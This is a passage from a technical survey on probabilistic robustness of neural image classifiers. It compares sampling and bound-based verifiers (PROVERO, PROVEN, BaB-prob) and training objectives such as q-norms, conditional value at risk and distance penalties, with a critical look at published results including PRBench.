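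Splitting can also miss a region whose probability is well above the cut-off. Suppose the failures fill a pocket with a probability of one in a million, and the lead stays high until just before the pocket's edge. Elsewhere, in a broad region, the lead gets close to zero without reaching it. The first 10,000 draws hit the pocket in about 1% of runs. In the other 99%, all the survivors end up in the broad region. The random walk can't leave that region because it rejects steps through points with a high lead, so these runs estimate a failure probability of zero.

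When one of the first draws hits the pocket, it survives every round because it has the lowest lead. By the fourth round, its copies make up the entire surviving tenth, and the estimate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but all 30 runs in a set would return zero about 74% of the time. Webb and colleagues base their error bars on 30 runs, so close agreement between them does not rule out a missed pocket. Plain sampling with 6.9 million draws would hit this pocket 99.9% of the time.

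### Testing against a limit

Someone who only needs to know whether the failure probability is within the tolerance $\rho$ does not have to estimate it. PROVERO, the program of Baluta and colleagues, answers this question with a series of tests. Each one takes two rates $a<b$ and draws

$$N=\frac{(\sqrt{3a}+\sqrt{2b})^2}{(b-a)^2}\,\ln\frac1\alpha$$

perturbations, which is enough to tell a failure probability of at most $a$ from one above $b$. Rates that are far apart are easy to distinguish. At 99% confidence, the formula gives 58 draws for telling 10% from 55%, but 4.6 million for telling 10% from 10.1%. PROVERO therefore starts with wide gaps on both sides of the tolerance and halves them until a test settles the question. It divides the permitted $\alpha$ among all the tests it might run.

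In one example, Baluta and colleagues need 4,246 draws to conclude that a true failure probability of 30% exceeds a tolerance of 10%. Estimating the probability to within a tenth of a percentage point would take over 55 million draws by their formula.

A "yes" can be much weaker than the tolerance suggests because of the test's error margin. In one set of MNIST tests, the tolerance was 0.01% and the margin 0.1 percentage points, so a "yes" meant only that the failure probability was below 0.11%, eleven times the tolerance. With these settings, PROVERO used 80,424 draws on average, 1/687 of the number required by the paper's estimation formula. But that formula is very conservative. A standard binomial test that accepts up to four failures can distinguish 0.01% from 0.11% at 99% confidence with about 10,600 draws.

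Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO, which uses sampling, on 38 networks with about 3,000 to 50 million hidden units. They compared it with ERAN, a verifier that looks for a proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the label. ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks. On the 33 MNIST networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs at perturbation sizes above 0.05. PROVERO gave an answer in over 95% of the cases that ERAN left open. However, PROVERO answers an easier question, so this does not make it the stronger verifier.

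### Searching for the probabilistic radius

Huang and colleagues use a similar test to search for the probabilistic radius. They first prove that finding an exact answer is intractable in general, because deciding whether the failure probability is within a tolerance is PP-complete. PP is a class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of all possible random choices lead to "yes", and it contains every problem in NP. For the proof, they build a ReLU network that evaluates a logical formula, so the share of inputs with a certain label equals the share of variable settings that make the formula true. No efficient method is known for deciding even whether that share is at least one half.

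Sampling avoids this difficulty by leaving a gap between the failure probabilities it has to distinguish. At a tolerance of 1%, Huang and colleagues' test should almost always accept a failure probability of 0.5% and almost always reject one of 1% or more. They set both error rates to 0.001.

Their printed formula for the number of draws does not achieve this, because it uses the variance $\rho(1-\rho)$ instead of the standard deviation $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. At a tolerance of 1%, the printed formula gives 891 draws, while the corrected one gives about 11,000. The error also affects the acceptance cut-off. With 891 draws, the test accepts with at most seven failures. When the true failure probability is exactly 1%, this happens about a third of the time, but it should happen only once in a thousand times.

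Their software appears to use the printed formula, because its running times are nearly proportional to the number of draws that formula gives. For one MNIST network, a test took 0.31 seconds at a tolerance of 0.1% (about 9,000 draws), 0.02 seconds at 1% (about 900), 0.41 seconds at 10% (about 12,000) and 1.38 seconds at 20% (about 38,000). The corrected formula would give slightly more draws at 1% than at 0.1%, which does not fit these times. The error probably has a modest effect on the published radii, because failures quickly become common once the noise is strong enough to cause any.

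These methods find the radius by bisection, which assumes that failures become more common as the ball grows. Even if that is false, the search ends with a radius that passed the test and a slightly larger one that failed. It reports the one that passed, and if the tests were correct, the network meets the tolerance at that radius. The assumption is needed only to conclude that no larger radius would pass, or that every smaller one would.

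Passing the test at one ball size guarantees almost nothing about even slightly smaller sizes, because volume changes so quickly with radius in high dimensions. Shrinking a CIFAR-10 ball by just 1% can multiply the share of failures by up to 26 trillion. Someone who needs a guarantee for a range of noise strengths therefore has to test many sizes or justify the assumption for the particular network.

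### Random noise on linear bounds

PROVEN needs no samples. It starts from the linear lower bounds that CROWN and similar methods compute for a label's lead, and replaces the worst perturbation with a random one. Let $\langle w,\delta\rangle+m$ be a lower bound on the lead over one competing label, valid for every perturbation in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of size $s$. The worst perturbation lowers this bound to $m-s\|w\|_1$. If the coordinates of $\delta$ are instead independent and symmetric around zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

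$$\mathbb P\big[\text{the competing label wins}\big]\le\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m^2}{2s^2\|w\|_2^2}\Big)$$

for positive $m$. The calculation takes almost no time once the linear bounds are available.

If all weights were equal and the linear bound stayed the same, accepting a failure probability of 0.01% would increase the certified size by a factor of 6.5 on MNIST and 12.9 on CIFAR-10. Weng and colleagues obtained much smaller gains. The table gives averages over ten images, with the number of layers and the units per layer for each network.

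| Network | Activation | Every perturbation | 99.99% of perturbations | 5% of perturbations | Gain at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | ReLU | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 | 78.9% |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | ReLU | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 | 76.1% |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | arctan | 0.02105 | 0.02796 | 0.02936 | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | ReLU | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 | 15.8% |
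| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | ReLU | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 10.6% |

Weng and colleagues summarise the gains as up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones, but their results include a gain of 76.1% for a large ReLU network. With looser linear bounds, the gain on both CIFAR-10 networks was only 1.6%.

The linear bounds limit the certified size because they have to hold throughout the ball and loosen quickly as it grows. Lowering the required share from 99.99% to 5% therefore barely changes that size. For example, the earlier network with two inputs and two hidden units has an exact radius of 0.3 at $(0.2,0)$, so uniform noise up to that size almost never causes a failure. But the linear bound there is $0.333+1.333\,x_2$, which is negative for $x_2<-0.25$, so the method can't exclude a failure probability of up to 8.3%.

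The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the noise. Blur or a change in lighting alters neighbouring pixels together, which violates the independence that Hoeffding's inequality requires. Weng and colleagues also cover Gaussian noise, including correlated noise, but it can fall outside the ball, where the linear bounds don't hold. Weng and colleagues therefore limit the standard deviation so that 99.7% of the noise lies inside. If that rule applies to each pixel separately, with a standard deviation of a third of the ball's radius, all 784 independent values of an MNIST image stay inside in only about 12% of draws. A 99.99% guarantee would need a standard deviation below about a fifth of the radius.

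The result covers one competing label at a time. With ten labels, the failure probabilities for the nine competitors can add up, so a 99.99% guarantee against each one gives only a 99.91% guarantee overall.

### Sampling only where failures are possible

Mangal and colleagues propose combining a proof with sampling. Since their definition concerns pairs of inputs, they first join two copies of the network into one that processes both inputs. They then use abstract interpretation, which analyses all possible runs of a program at once, to work backwards from the outputs that violate the requirement. This gives a set of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) that contains every violating pair and usually many harmless ones. Importance sampling draws pairs only from these polyhedra and weights the results by how likely such pairs are.

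This can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose the polyhedra have a total probability of 0.0001. Violations then occur less than once in a million draws from the whole distribution if they make up less than 1% of the polyhedra's probability. Showing this at 99.9% confidence takes 691 draws from the polyhedra without a violation, compared with 6.9 million from the whole distribution. Even without any draws, the polyhedra's total probability is a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation.

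This proposal is untested, and several of its steps could fail in practice. For a deep network, the polyhedra might cover nearly the whole input space, which would remove the saving. Calculating their probability is hard in high dimensions. The printed algorithm adds up the estimates for all polyhedra, so it counts violations twice where two polyhedra overlap. It also compares the final estimate with the tolerance without allowing for sampling error, so its answer is not a proof.

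### Proven intervals for the probability

Recent verifiers compute lower and upper bounds on the failure probability, which they can tighten as far as computing time allows. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into boxes and uses CROWN to classify each as entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided. Under Gaussian noise, the probability that an input falls in a given box is easy to calculate exactly. If the safe boxes have a total probability of 97% and the unsafe ones 1%, the failure probability must lie between 1% and 3%.

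The method then splits the undecided box with the highest probability. It samples points in the box, favouring those near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs. It then fits a regression tree to the samples, which cuts the box along that boundary. The samples only determine where to cut, so an unlucky sample makes the method slower but doesn't invalidate the interval. Li and colleagues report a speed-up of up to ten times over basic branch and bound. Their tests include an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a rocket-landing controller, which have far fewer inputs than an MNIST image, where halving the range of each of the 784 pixels once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

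The starting box has to be finite, and Li and colleagues suggest one that contains more than 99.999% of the noise. The noise outside it stays undecided, so showing a failure probability below one in a million would require a larger box.

For inputs with many dimensions, *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the signs of hidden units instead. Each branch fixes some of these signs, and linear bounds then give a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the input falls in the branch and the output is correct. The program adds the limits over all branches and keeps splitting the branch with the widest gap between its limits. Once every sign in a ReLU network is fixed, the bounds are exact. In the network with two hidden units, the 8.3% that linear bounds could not exclude falls to zero after splitting on both signs.

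Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. They report that it consistently outperformed earlier methods on problems with medium to high input dimension, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The number of branches can still double with each hidden unit whose sign varies, as in exact verification of a single ball.

The proof also assumes that the program can calculate each branch's probability. Wang and Tsiotras describe this as easy for Gaussian noise, which is true for a single linear constraint. A branch with dozens of constraints generally needs numerical integration, which introduces error. For other distributions they allow Monte Carlo sampling, but then the result is not a strict proof, because it again has some chance $\alpha$ of being wrong.

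## Can training replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one?

Adversarial training has two sharp cut-offs. It excludes any perturbation even slightly larger than the threshold, and among the rest, only the worst one affects the loss, however rare it is. Other training objectives soften one of these cut-offs or the other.

### Discounting rare failures

Suppose an input has ten equally likely perturbations, nine with a loss of 0.1 and one with a loss of 5. Training on random noise minimises the average, 0.59, and adversarial training minimises the maximum, 5. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a scale between the two, the $q$-norm of the loss:

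$$\|\ell\|_q=\Big(\mathbb E_{\delta\sim Q}\big[\ell(x+\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this is the average, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum. In the example, $q=4$ gives $\big((9\times0.1^4+5^4)/10\big)^{1/4}\approx2.81$, and $q=100$ gives 4.89.

If failures have loss $M$ and probability $p$, and all other losses are negligible, the $q$-norm of the loss is about $M\,p^{1/q}$. A larger $q$ therefore gives rare failures more weight. For a failure with a loss of 5 and a probability of one in a million, the norm is about 0.16 at $q=4$ and about 2.5, half the loss, at $q=20$.

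Plain sampling underestimates the $q$-norm when $q$ is large, because it rarely hits the perturbations that dominate the average. Rice and colleagues instead draw perturbations with probability proportional to $\ell^t$ times their original density, and raise $t$ gradually from 0 to $q$. The geometric mean of the sampled losses estimates the $q$-norm. In the example with $q=4$, about 85% of the samples would land on the perturbation with loss 5, and the geometric mean of all the sampled losses is again 2.81.

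The table shows their estimates for CIFAR-10 networks at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.03.

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Noise training gives the lowest loss at $q=1$ and $q=10$, and adversarial training gives the lowest from $q=100$ upward, so the choice of $q$ can reverse a ranking, just as the choice of threshold can. Even at $q=1000$, the ordinary network's loss is far below its loss under attack, which is consistent with adversarial perturbations being rare in high dimensions.

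Training on the $q$-norm is slow because every update needs many samples. On MNIST, training at $q=1000$ gave a loss under attack of 1.65, compared with 11.65 for ordinary training and 0.27 for adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found the computation a serious obstacle on CIFAR-10.

### Ignoring the worst perturbations

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues object that $q$ has no clear relationship to robustness and is therefore hard to choose. They make the same objection to the soft maximum, $\frac1t\log\mathbb E[e^{t\ell}]$, which gives 2.76 in the example at $t=1$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection.

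Their own objective has a parameter with a plain meaning, the tolerance $\rho$. For each input they minimise

$$u_\rho=\min\big\{u:\ \mathbb P_{\delta\sim Q}[\ell(x+\delta)>u]\le\rho\big\},$$

the largest loss that remains after discarding the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations. In the example, discarding the worst tenth leaves 0.1.

This quantity is hard to optimise, so they train on an upper bound from finance called the conditional value at risk:

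$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_\alpha\Big\{\alpha+\frac{\mathbb E[\max(0,\ell-\alpha)]}{\rho}\Big\}.$$

For a continuous distribution of losses, the surrogate equals the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations. In the example, the worst tenth is the single perturbation with loss 5, so at $\rho=0.1$ the surrogate is 5, while the original objective is 0.1. The surrogate then trains only on the perturbation that the definition ignores. At $\rho=0.2$ the surrogate falls to 2.55, and at $\rho=1$ it is the average over all perturbations.

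The algorithm draws several random perturbations of each training image and adjusts $\alpha$ in a few gradient steps. It then updates the network using the samples with a loss above $\alpha$. Since every sample is random, failures that are rare enough never appear in training.

Robey and colleagues prove that this kind of robustness barely reduces accuracy in a simple model with a linear classifier and two classes, each a spherical Gaussian. The best classifier against an adversary who can perturb inputs by up to $\epsilon$ in $\ell_2$ norm shifts the class means towards each other by $\epsilon$. With a tolerance of $\rho$, the shift is only the distance from the centre of the perturbation ball to a cap that contains a share $\rho$ of the ball's volume.

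The flat-boundary approximation gives a shift of about $0.042\,\epsilon$ for 3,072 coordinates and a tolerance of 1%. The best probabilistically robust classifier is therefore the best adversarially robust classifier for a perturbation about 4% as large. Robey and colleagues describe a phase transition at $\rho=0$, since for any fixed positive tolerance the loss of accuracy vanishes as $d$ grows. Probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy so little in this model because it requires very little protection against an adversary.

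They also construct a family of classifiers that needs far fewer training examples at a positive tolerance than at zero, but this does not show that neural networks behave the same way.

### Charging for distance

Both the $q$-norm and the tolerance keep a sharp limit on the size of a perturbation. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, remove it. Their adversary may move an input any distance but pays for it, typically in proportion to the squared distance:

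$$\phi_\gamma(x)=\max_\delta\big\{\ell(x+\delta)-\gamma\|\delta\|^2\big\}.$$

Suppose the loss is 0.1 everywhere except at one failure with a loss of 5, and $\gamma=5$.

| Distance to the failure | Counted loss at a fixed threshold of 0.3 | Counted loss with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 5 | 4.58 |
| 0.31 | 0.1 | 4.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 3.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The failure counts for steadily less as the distance from the original input grows, until at about 0.99 the adversary does better to leave the input unchanged. This still limits how far the adversary will go, but the counted loss does not jump at that limit.

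The penalty also produces a different perturbation size for each input. If the loss rises at a constant rate $g$, the adversary moves the input by $g/(2\gamma)$. At $\gamma=4$, the input moves by 0.25 if $g=2$ and by 0.5 if $g=4$. Training thus uses larger perturbations where the network is more sensitive, whereas the instance-adaptive training of Balaji and colleagues shrinks the radius where attacks succeed.

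The penalty corresponds to a budget that the adversary divides among the inputs. If the average squared distance is at most $B$, the average loss is at most $\gamma B$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$, for any $\gamma\ge0$. In the example with two slopes, suppose both inputs start with a loss of 0.1. The adversary's moves have an average squared distance of 0.156 and raise the average loss to 1.35. The bound is $0.625+0.725=1.35$, so no other moves within the same budget can raise the average loss further. This certificate bounds the average loss but does not guarantee that any particular input keeps its label.

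Penalising distance can also make the worst perturbation easier to find. If the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$, the penalised loss has a single peak once $2\gamma>L$, and gradient ascent finds it, whereas the loss inside a fixed ball can have many peaks. But a large $\gamma$ keeps the perturbations small, so Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness. The argument also needs smooth activation functions. For ReLU networks, they prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard.

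Their training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about as long as other adversarial training. They report that it matches or outperforms heuristic methods when the perturbations are imperceptible.

### A wrong label with no loss

Because of its tolerance, Robey and colleagues' objective can assign no loss to a misclassified input, a flaw that Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) identified in *It begins with a boundary*. Suppose a classifier returns red at a blue input and in a thin spike around it, but blue in the rest of the ball. If the spike fills less than a share $\rho$ of the ball, the objective assigns the input no loss.

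Bungert and colleagues fix this by using whichever is larger, the loss at the unperturbed input or the probabilistic loss. Zhang and Sun's measure has the same safeguard. If each error counts as 1, the corrected objective splits into two parts:

$$\text{share misclassified}\;+\;\text{share correctly classified with failure probability above }\rho .$$

Only inputs near the decision boundary contribute to the second part. Bungert and colleagues show that, as the balls shrink, the ratio of this part to the ball's radius approaches the length of the boundary, weighted by how much data lies along it. They therefore call it a probabilistic perimeter. The corrected objective is in effect ordinary training with a penalty for boundaries that run through dense data.

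They then replace the sharp tolerance with any function $\Psi$ of the failure probability. This puts most of the objectives on one scale. The table gives the loss for a correctly classified input when each failure has a loss of 1 and the tolerance is 1%.

| Objective | $\Psi(p)$ | $p=0.1\%$ | $p=0.5\%$ | $p=2\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over noise | $p$ | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| $q$-norm, $q=4$ | $p^{1/4}$ | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
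| Sharp tolerance | 1 if $p>\rho$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional value at risk | $\min(p/\rho,1)$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worst case | 1 if $p>0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The conditional value at risk is therefore a gradual version of the tolerance. Bungert and colleagues prove that if $\Psi$ is concave and never decreases, some classifier minimizes the objective. They do not prove this for the sharp tolerance.

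In their example, a red and a blue input have overlapping balls, and the tolerance is 0.9 times the overlap's share of a ball. If a classifier divides the overlap into red and blue stripes of equal total area, both inputs pass, and the objective is zero however fine the stripes are. A sharp tolerance therefore does not penalize a jagged boundary as long as each input's share of wrong neighbours stays within the tolerance.

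The correction also helps the objective range from ordinary to adversarial training, as Robey and colleagues wanted. As the tolerance goes to zero, the lowest attainable values of the corrected and uncorrected surrogates both approach that of adversarial training, under mild conditions on the noise. But the best classifiers need not approach an adversarially robust one, because noise drawn from a continuous distribution never lands exactly on a neighbouring data point. At the other extreme, as $\rho$ in $\min(p/\rho,1)$ grows without limit, the corrected objective becomes ordinary training, but the uncorrected one becomes zero for every classifier.

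In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bungert and colleagues found that the correction did not reduce accuracy. This makes it easy to adopt, but the result doesn't show how often trained networks have such spikes.

### The first experiments

Robey and colleagues compared their method with ordinary, noise-based and adversarial training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for uniform noise and attacks of up to 8/255. The last column shows the share of all test images that kept the correct label in at least 99% of random perturbations.

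| Training | Clean | Random noise | Attack | At most 1% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Random noise | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| $q$-norm | 85.07% | 84.41% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 84.69% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

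The probabilistically robust network is nearly as accurate on clean images as the ordinary one, but it gives almost no protection against an attack. At a tolerance of 1%, it leads the best alternative by 5.65 percentage points, slightly less than the "more than six" that the paper claims. Its lead is smaller on SVHN (1.8 points) and MNIST (0.2 points).

The noise baseline looks weak. A network trained on random noise should do better on random noise than an ordinary network, but it does slightly worse. The last column is also imprecise because it uses 100 random perturbations per image. An image with a true failure probability of 2% would pass about 40% of the time.

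Robey and colleagues also report that lowering the tolerance during training raises accuracy under attack and reduces clean accuracy. They measured accuracy under attack with one gradient-based attack, PGD, so it is unclear whether the gain would be the same under a stronger attack.

### Does adversarial training already give probabilistic robustness?

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark of 229 networks, covering 13 training methods, 10 architectures and seven datasets, from MNIST to a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The measures include clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, robustness to random noise, the gap between training and test results, and training time.

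The table shows some of their results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255). Their score for random noise covers only images the network classifies correctly. The next column multiplies this score by clean accuracy to give the share of all test images that are both correctly classified and within the 1% tolerance.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | At most 1% failures, correctly classified images | Same, all images | Seconds per pass |
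|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 3 |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 44.77% | 98.14% | 85.9% | 27 |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 160 |

Among correctly classified images, adversarial training gives high probabilistic robustness, although it doesn't optimize for it. All six adversarial methods in this comparison scored above 97%, higher than both methods that train on random noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there may be little practical need for separate methods to train for probabilistic robustness.

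That conclusion depends on excluding misclassified images. Training on uniform noise scores highest when all images are counted, 3.5 points ahead of the best adversarial method shown and 7.2 ahead of PGD, because its higher clean accuracy more than makes up for its lower stability. It also takes about a tenth of the time.

The measure used by Robey and colleagues compares each noisy label with the true one, so a stable wrong label already counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless exclude misclassified images, because they do not consider a stable wrong label meaningful robustness. This exclusion inflates the scores of inaccurate networks. One adversarially trained network scored 97.85% even though it classified only 73.98% of clean images correctly.

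Adversarial training does better at larger perturbations under either way of counting. With uniform noise of 0.12, four times the size used in training, the noise-trained network keeps the correct label in 70.48% of cases, against 94.85% for PGD. Over all images, the figures are about 66% and 80%. At 0.08, however, the noise-trained network is still ahead of PGD over all images, by about 86% to 82%.

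How well training on noise works also depends on which noise is used. Under Gaussian noise at a setting of 0.12, the network trained on uniform noise kept 49.32% of its correct labels, the one trained on Gaussian noise kept 70.46%, and the one trained adversarially with PGD kept 91.54%. The adversarially trained network held up well under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, although it wasn't trained on any of them.

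The more elaborate targeted methods look less useful. The conditional value-at-risk method took twice as long as PGD, although Robey and colleagues had reported that it needed considerably less computation than adversarial training. Plain noise training also beat it on both clean accuracy and robustness to noise. The conditional value-at-risk method may not have been run at its best settings, since its clean accuracy is about 4 points below the original result. The hybrid method, which trains on adversarial examples from large regions of failure, scores 0.1 points higher than KL-PGD on the tolerance measure, but its clean accuracy is 1.2 points lower and it takes six times as long.

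Zhang and colleagues also report that targeted methods have a smaller gap between training and test results. For average robustness to noise at 0.03, the gap is 11.4 points for PGD and 4.8 for uniform noise. If the test score were 99.63%, the gap could be at most 0.37 points, so these gaps must include misclassified images. Much of the difference may therefore be ordinary overfitting on clean images.

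### Should rare failures shape the classifier?

Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss in adversarial training, and that a classifier should not overcompensate for them. They point to engineering fields that require a constraint to hold with high probability instead of always. Zhang and Sun add that safety certification in aviation accepts a small probability of failure. The Gaussian model supports this view, as does the gap of 6 to 10 points in clean accuracy between noise training and both PGD and KL-PGD.

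The objection to this training is that an attacker looks for exactly the failures it ignores, and the attack results support this objection. The probabilistically robust CIFAR-10 network of Robey and colleagues kept 0.71% accuracy under attack, less than a network with ordinary training. In PRBench, the network trained on the conditional value at risk had 41.79% accuracy under a ten-step attack, but stronger attacks reduced this to zero. The gain that Robey and colleagues found at low tolerances might also disappear under stronger attacks.

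Neither result refutes the other side's position, because random noise and an attacker are different threats. Aviation's accepted failure rates apply to events that nobody deliberately directs at a system's weakest point. Where noise is the only threat, low accuracy under attack is no reason to reject a classifier. The harder problem in that case is determining the noise distribution, as Wang and colleagues' work with learned distributions showed.

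Rare failures also probably don't force the loss of accuracy. The separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured suggests that the loss comes at least partly from current training methods. KL-PGD is almost 4 points more accurate than PGD on clean images and only 1.6 points worse under AutoAttack, so some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without ignoring any perturbation.

The distance penalty avoids the objection in another way, because it gives less weight to failures farther from the input, regardless of how rare they are. The nearest failure keeps almost its full weight even if random noise would never produce it.

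Some attackers fall between noise and full knowledge of the network. An attacker who can make $k$ random attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$\Psi(p)=1-(1-p)^k .$$

With 100 attempts, a failure probability of 0.1% counts as 0.10 and 5% counts as 0.99. This function is concave and never decreases, so the existence proof of Bungert and colleagues covers it. It is as gradual as the $q$-norm, and its parameter is the number of attempts, which a designer could estimate or enforce.
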